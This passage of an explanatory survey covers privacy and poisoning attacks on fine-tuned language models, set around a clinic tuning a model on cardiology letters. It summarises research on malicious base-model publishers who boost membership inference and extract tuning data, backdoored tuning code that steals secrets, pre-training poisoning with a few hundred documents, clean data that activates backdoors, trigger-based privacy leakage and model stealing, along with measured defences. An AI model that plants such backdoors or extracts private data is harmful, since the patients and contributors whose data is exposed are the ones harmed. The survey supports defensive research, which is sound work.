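Tuning teaches a model both what the clinic's letters have in common and what is peculiar to each one, but only the latter reveals which letters were used. With an ordinary base model, tuning might lower the loss by 0.7 for unused letters and 0.9 for used ones. The part of that drop that comes from learning the shared style varies from letter to letter and hides the difference. If the publisher has already trained the base model on other cardiology letters, the model has little left to learn about the style, and the same amount of tuning might lower the loss by 0.1 for unused letters and 0.4 for used ones.

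The attack in *PreCurious* uses this effect. The publisher needs text from the same distribution as the victim's data, but not the victim's own texts. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the publisher as much text as the victim had, and trained the smallest GPT-2 model for 20 passes. The table shows TPRs at an FPR of 1%, and the attacker has a reference model in every case.

| Tuning method and base model | Enron emails | Biomedical abstracts | Newspaper articles |
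|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ordinary | 3.1% | 26.6% | 36.7% |
| LoRA, prepared | 17.4% | 52.7% | 98.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, ordinary | 14.2% | 90.2% | 66.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, prepared | 30.2% | 100% | 100% |

Twenty passes is a lot, but the attack also worked after five on the largest model tested, which has 774 million parameters. With a method similar to LoRA, the true-positive rate on Enron emails rose from 6.4% to 29.3%.

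Preparing the base model helps almost only an attacker who has a good reference model. In a test without a reference, the AUC on Enron emails was 0.553 for a more lightly prepared base model and 0.550 for an ordinary one. The publisher always has a good reference because it has the exact weights the victim started from.

A quality check wouldn't put the victim off the model the attacker prepared. After fine-tuning with LoRA on Enron emails, that model had a perplexity of 17.1 on new text, compared with 20.1 for the ordinary model (lower is better). A clinic might well choose a model because it already writes good cardiology letters, but that same ability makes the model dangerous.

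### Recovering the tuning text

Rashid and colleagues also tested extraction by a publisher who knows the first fifth of each text. After full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, the attacker could complete 177 of 500 news abstracts, up from 93 with an ordinary base model. For records of personal details, the number rose from 8 to 32.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing any of the victim's training text. The attacker publishes a base model trained to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user requests from its training data. The model still does this after the victim tunes it, but it now repeats the requests in the victim's data. The attacker needs only text access to the tuned model.

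The experiments covered four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each tuned on 5,000 examples. In the best case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the requests word for word, or 94.9% if told their opening words. With the same instruction, preparing the base model raised recovery from 9.1% to 39.6% of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The attack can take up to 2,000 outputs for each of 50 or more opening words, and the attacker has to separate real requests from invented ones. It also depends on the training software computing the loss on the user's request as well as on the answer, as some popular software does, which makes the model memorise both. If the clinic's examples pair a doctor's notes with the finished letter, computing the loss only on the letter should protect the notes from this attack, but not the letter.

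A clinic that downloads a genuine base model may still have a dishonest contributor. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker who wrote about 2% of the tuning examples extracted more of the other contributors' data than a malicious publisher did, using the method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues. The publisher had used about 49% of its own training examples to plant a backdoor.

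Some publishers also supply code that the user runs during tuning. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that finds secrets such as passwords and phone numbers in the tuning data and makes the model memorise them. The attacker then collects the secrets by querying the finished assistant, even though the clinic's letters never leave the building.

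### Defences and what they cost

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues tested several common ways of tuning and running a model, using GPT-Neo 125M and the more varied personal details. QLoRA applies LoRA to a base model with weights stored at lower precision.

| Measure | TPR at 1% FPR, ordinary base | TPR at 1% FPR, prepared base | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 87.4% | 3.19 |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% | 3.31–3.38 |
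| 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.36–3.43 |
| Converting the finished model to 4 bits | 4.5% | 15.0% | 3.58 |
| Revealing only the five most probable tokens | 2.8% | 44.8% | 3.19 |

The rise in loss from 3.19 to 3.58 makes the true token about a third less probable on average. QLoRA looks like a better trade-off, but only in this experiment. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that their extraction attack still works against LoRA and low-precision models. Longer training can make their attack stronger, though one might expect it to remove the backdoor.

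Differential privacy also protects against a malicious publisher, because the guarantee holds whatever weights the tuning starts from. With ε = 1, a publisher's attack on a single record can have a TPR of at most 2.7% at an FPR of 1%, provided the code that adds the noise is genuine.

With a weaker guarantee, such as ε = 8, the clinic depends on real attackers falling far short of the worst case, and preparing the base model can bring an attacker closer to it. At ε = 10, Rashid and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.51 for raw loss on a model trained from an ordinary base. Part of that difference comes from using the base model as a reference, which the raw-loss attack didn't do. The protection also made the model worse, raising perplexity on new text from about 68 to 101.

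Liu and colleagues report that even at ε = 0.05, their attacker extracted three email addresses that a model from an ordinary base did not expose. The attacker had a published copy of the emails with the addresses removed. At this ε, and with negligible δ, one email can change the probability of any outcome by only about 5%, so a single email can hardly explain the result. The addresses may have occurred in many emails, or the attacker may have guessed them from the context.

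The easiest precaution is to check where the model came from. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show whether someone has altered a copy of a well-known model, but not whether the original publisher was dishonest. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Hugging Face has introduced signatures and automatic scanning, but few publishers use them and there is no standard integrity check across sites. Safer file formats stop a download from running hidden code when it loads, but they don't prevent harmful behavior caused by the weights themselves.

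### Poisoned pages in pre-training

Backdoors are the main danger from people who write training data but have no interest in the clinic's letters. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which made larger models seem harder to attack because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pre-training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data.

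A web author can easily write 250 pages, but it is less clear whether those pages could do any harm, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model and is easy to notice. More training on clean text also weakened a similar backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For Llama, raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Model size may matter more. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned tuning data.

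*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reaches the opposite conclusion for a different attack, that the percentage of poisoned examples matters and not the number. In its comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This can't settle the question, because 2,000 examples may already have been more than enough for the attack to work.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

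Adding clean data to poisoned data can create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect.

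In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attaches German to the task, and ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model of how much of the behaviour appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

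L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean examples are added.

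The formula also suggests why the result is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues. When matching clean data is plentiful, the last term almost vanishes and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Pre-training always involves plenty of clean text, and the fine-tuning experiments with harmful requests included matching requests without the trigger, so neither experiment tested poisoned examples on their own.

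The effect also occurred with behaviour that matters more for safety. Clarke and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The figure was 15.7% when four fifths of the training examples were honest answers under a normal instruction.

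Tuning a test model on each contributor's data separately would therefore miss this kind of poison. If a contractor's letters all mention one hospital, the clinic's other letters could provide the contrast that activates the backdoor. The clinic could tune one test model on all the data and another on everything except the contractor's letters, but it would still have to guess the trigger to see a difference. All the language-model results come from two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of the results used LoRA tuning. The effect needs a minimum amount of poison, which was about 500 lists in the German experiment.

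### Backdoors in LoRA, soft prompts and in-context examples

Wen, Wang and colleagues compared backdoors, as well as membership inference, across three adaptation methods. They added examples with a trigger word and a wrong label to the adaptation data, and measured how often the trigger then produced that label. With LoRA and soft prompts, the attack worked better as the poisoned share rose from 10% to 75%, and accuracy on clean text fell slightly. With in-context examples, the attack did little better than chance even when three of the four examples were poisoned.

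This reverses the ranking for privacy, where in-context examples leaked most. But the largest model in the comparison was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023. Wen, Wang and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on their pre-trained knowledge than on a few examples in the prompt. A newer model that follows its examples more closely might also follow poisoned ones. The shares of data poisoned are also very high for a realistic contributor.

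Neither clean in-context examples nor clean fine-tuning protects against a backdoor that is already in the base model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) planted backdoors in models trained to carry out tasks for a user, then tuned the models further on clean data. The backdoors survived, in one case even after tuning on the original dataset with all the poisoned examples removed. A detector that looks for suspicious changes in the weights raised too many false alarms to be of much use.

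A backdoor can also make a model leak private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) tuned four models on data in which the style of the answers depended on a trigger word. The models handled private information normally in ordinary tests but disclosed more of it when the trigger was present. A contributor could use such a backdoor to make the clinic's assistant more likely to disclose whatever is in its prompt, including letters that were never in any training data.

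### Copying the adapted model

In model stealing, the attacker trains a copy of the clinic's model and needs no influence over the clinic's own training. Wen, Wang and colleagues sent texts to an adapted model, recorded the labels it returned, and used them to tune the same base model with LoRA. The attacker has text-only access to the target but must know which base model it uses.

Agreement is the share of new texts to which the copy and the target give the same label. On DBPedia, 1,000 queries were enough for agreement above 80% with all three base models, from the smallest GPT-2 to LLaMA 7B. The adaptation method made no important difference. The attacker doesn't need real data. With 2,000 queries, texts written by GPT-3.5 usually worked almost as well as texts from the target's own distribution, and in some tests on news topics and question types they worked better.

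Agreement of 80% may not indicate theft, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of texts, even if neither has copied the other. The LoRA target had also needed only 300 labelled records, fewer than the number of texts the attacker sent. The attacker does avoid the work of labelling, which could be considerable if the labels are a cardiologist's judgments of urgency. These experiments only involved sorting texts into a few classes, so they don't show how many queries it would take to copy a model that writes whole letters.
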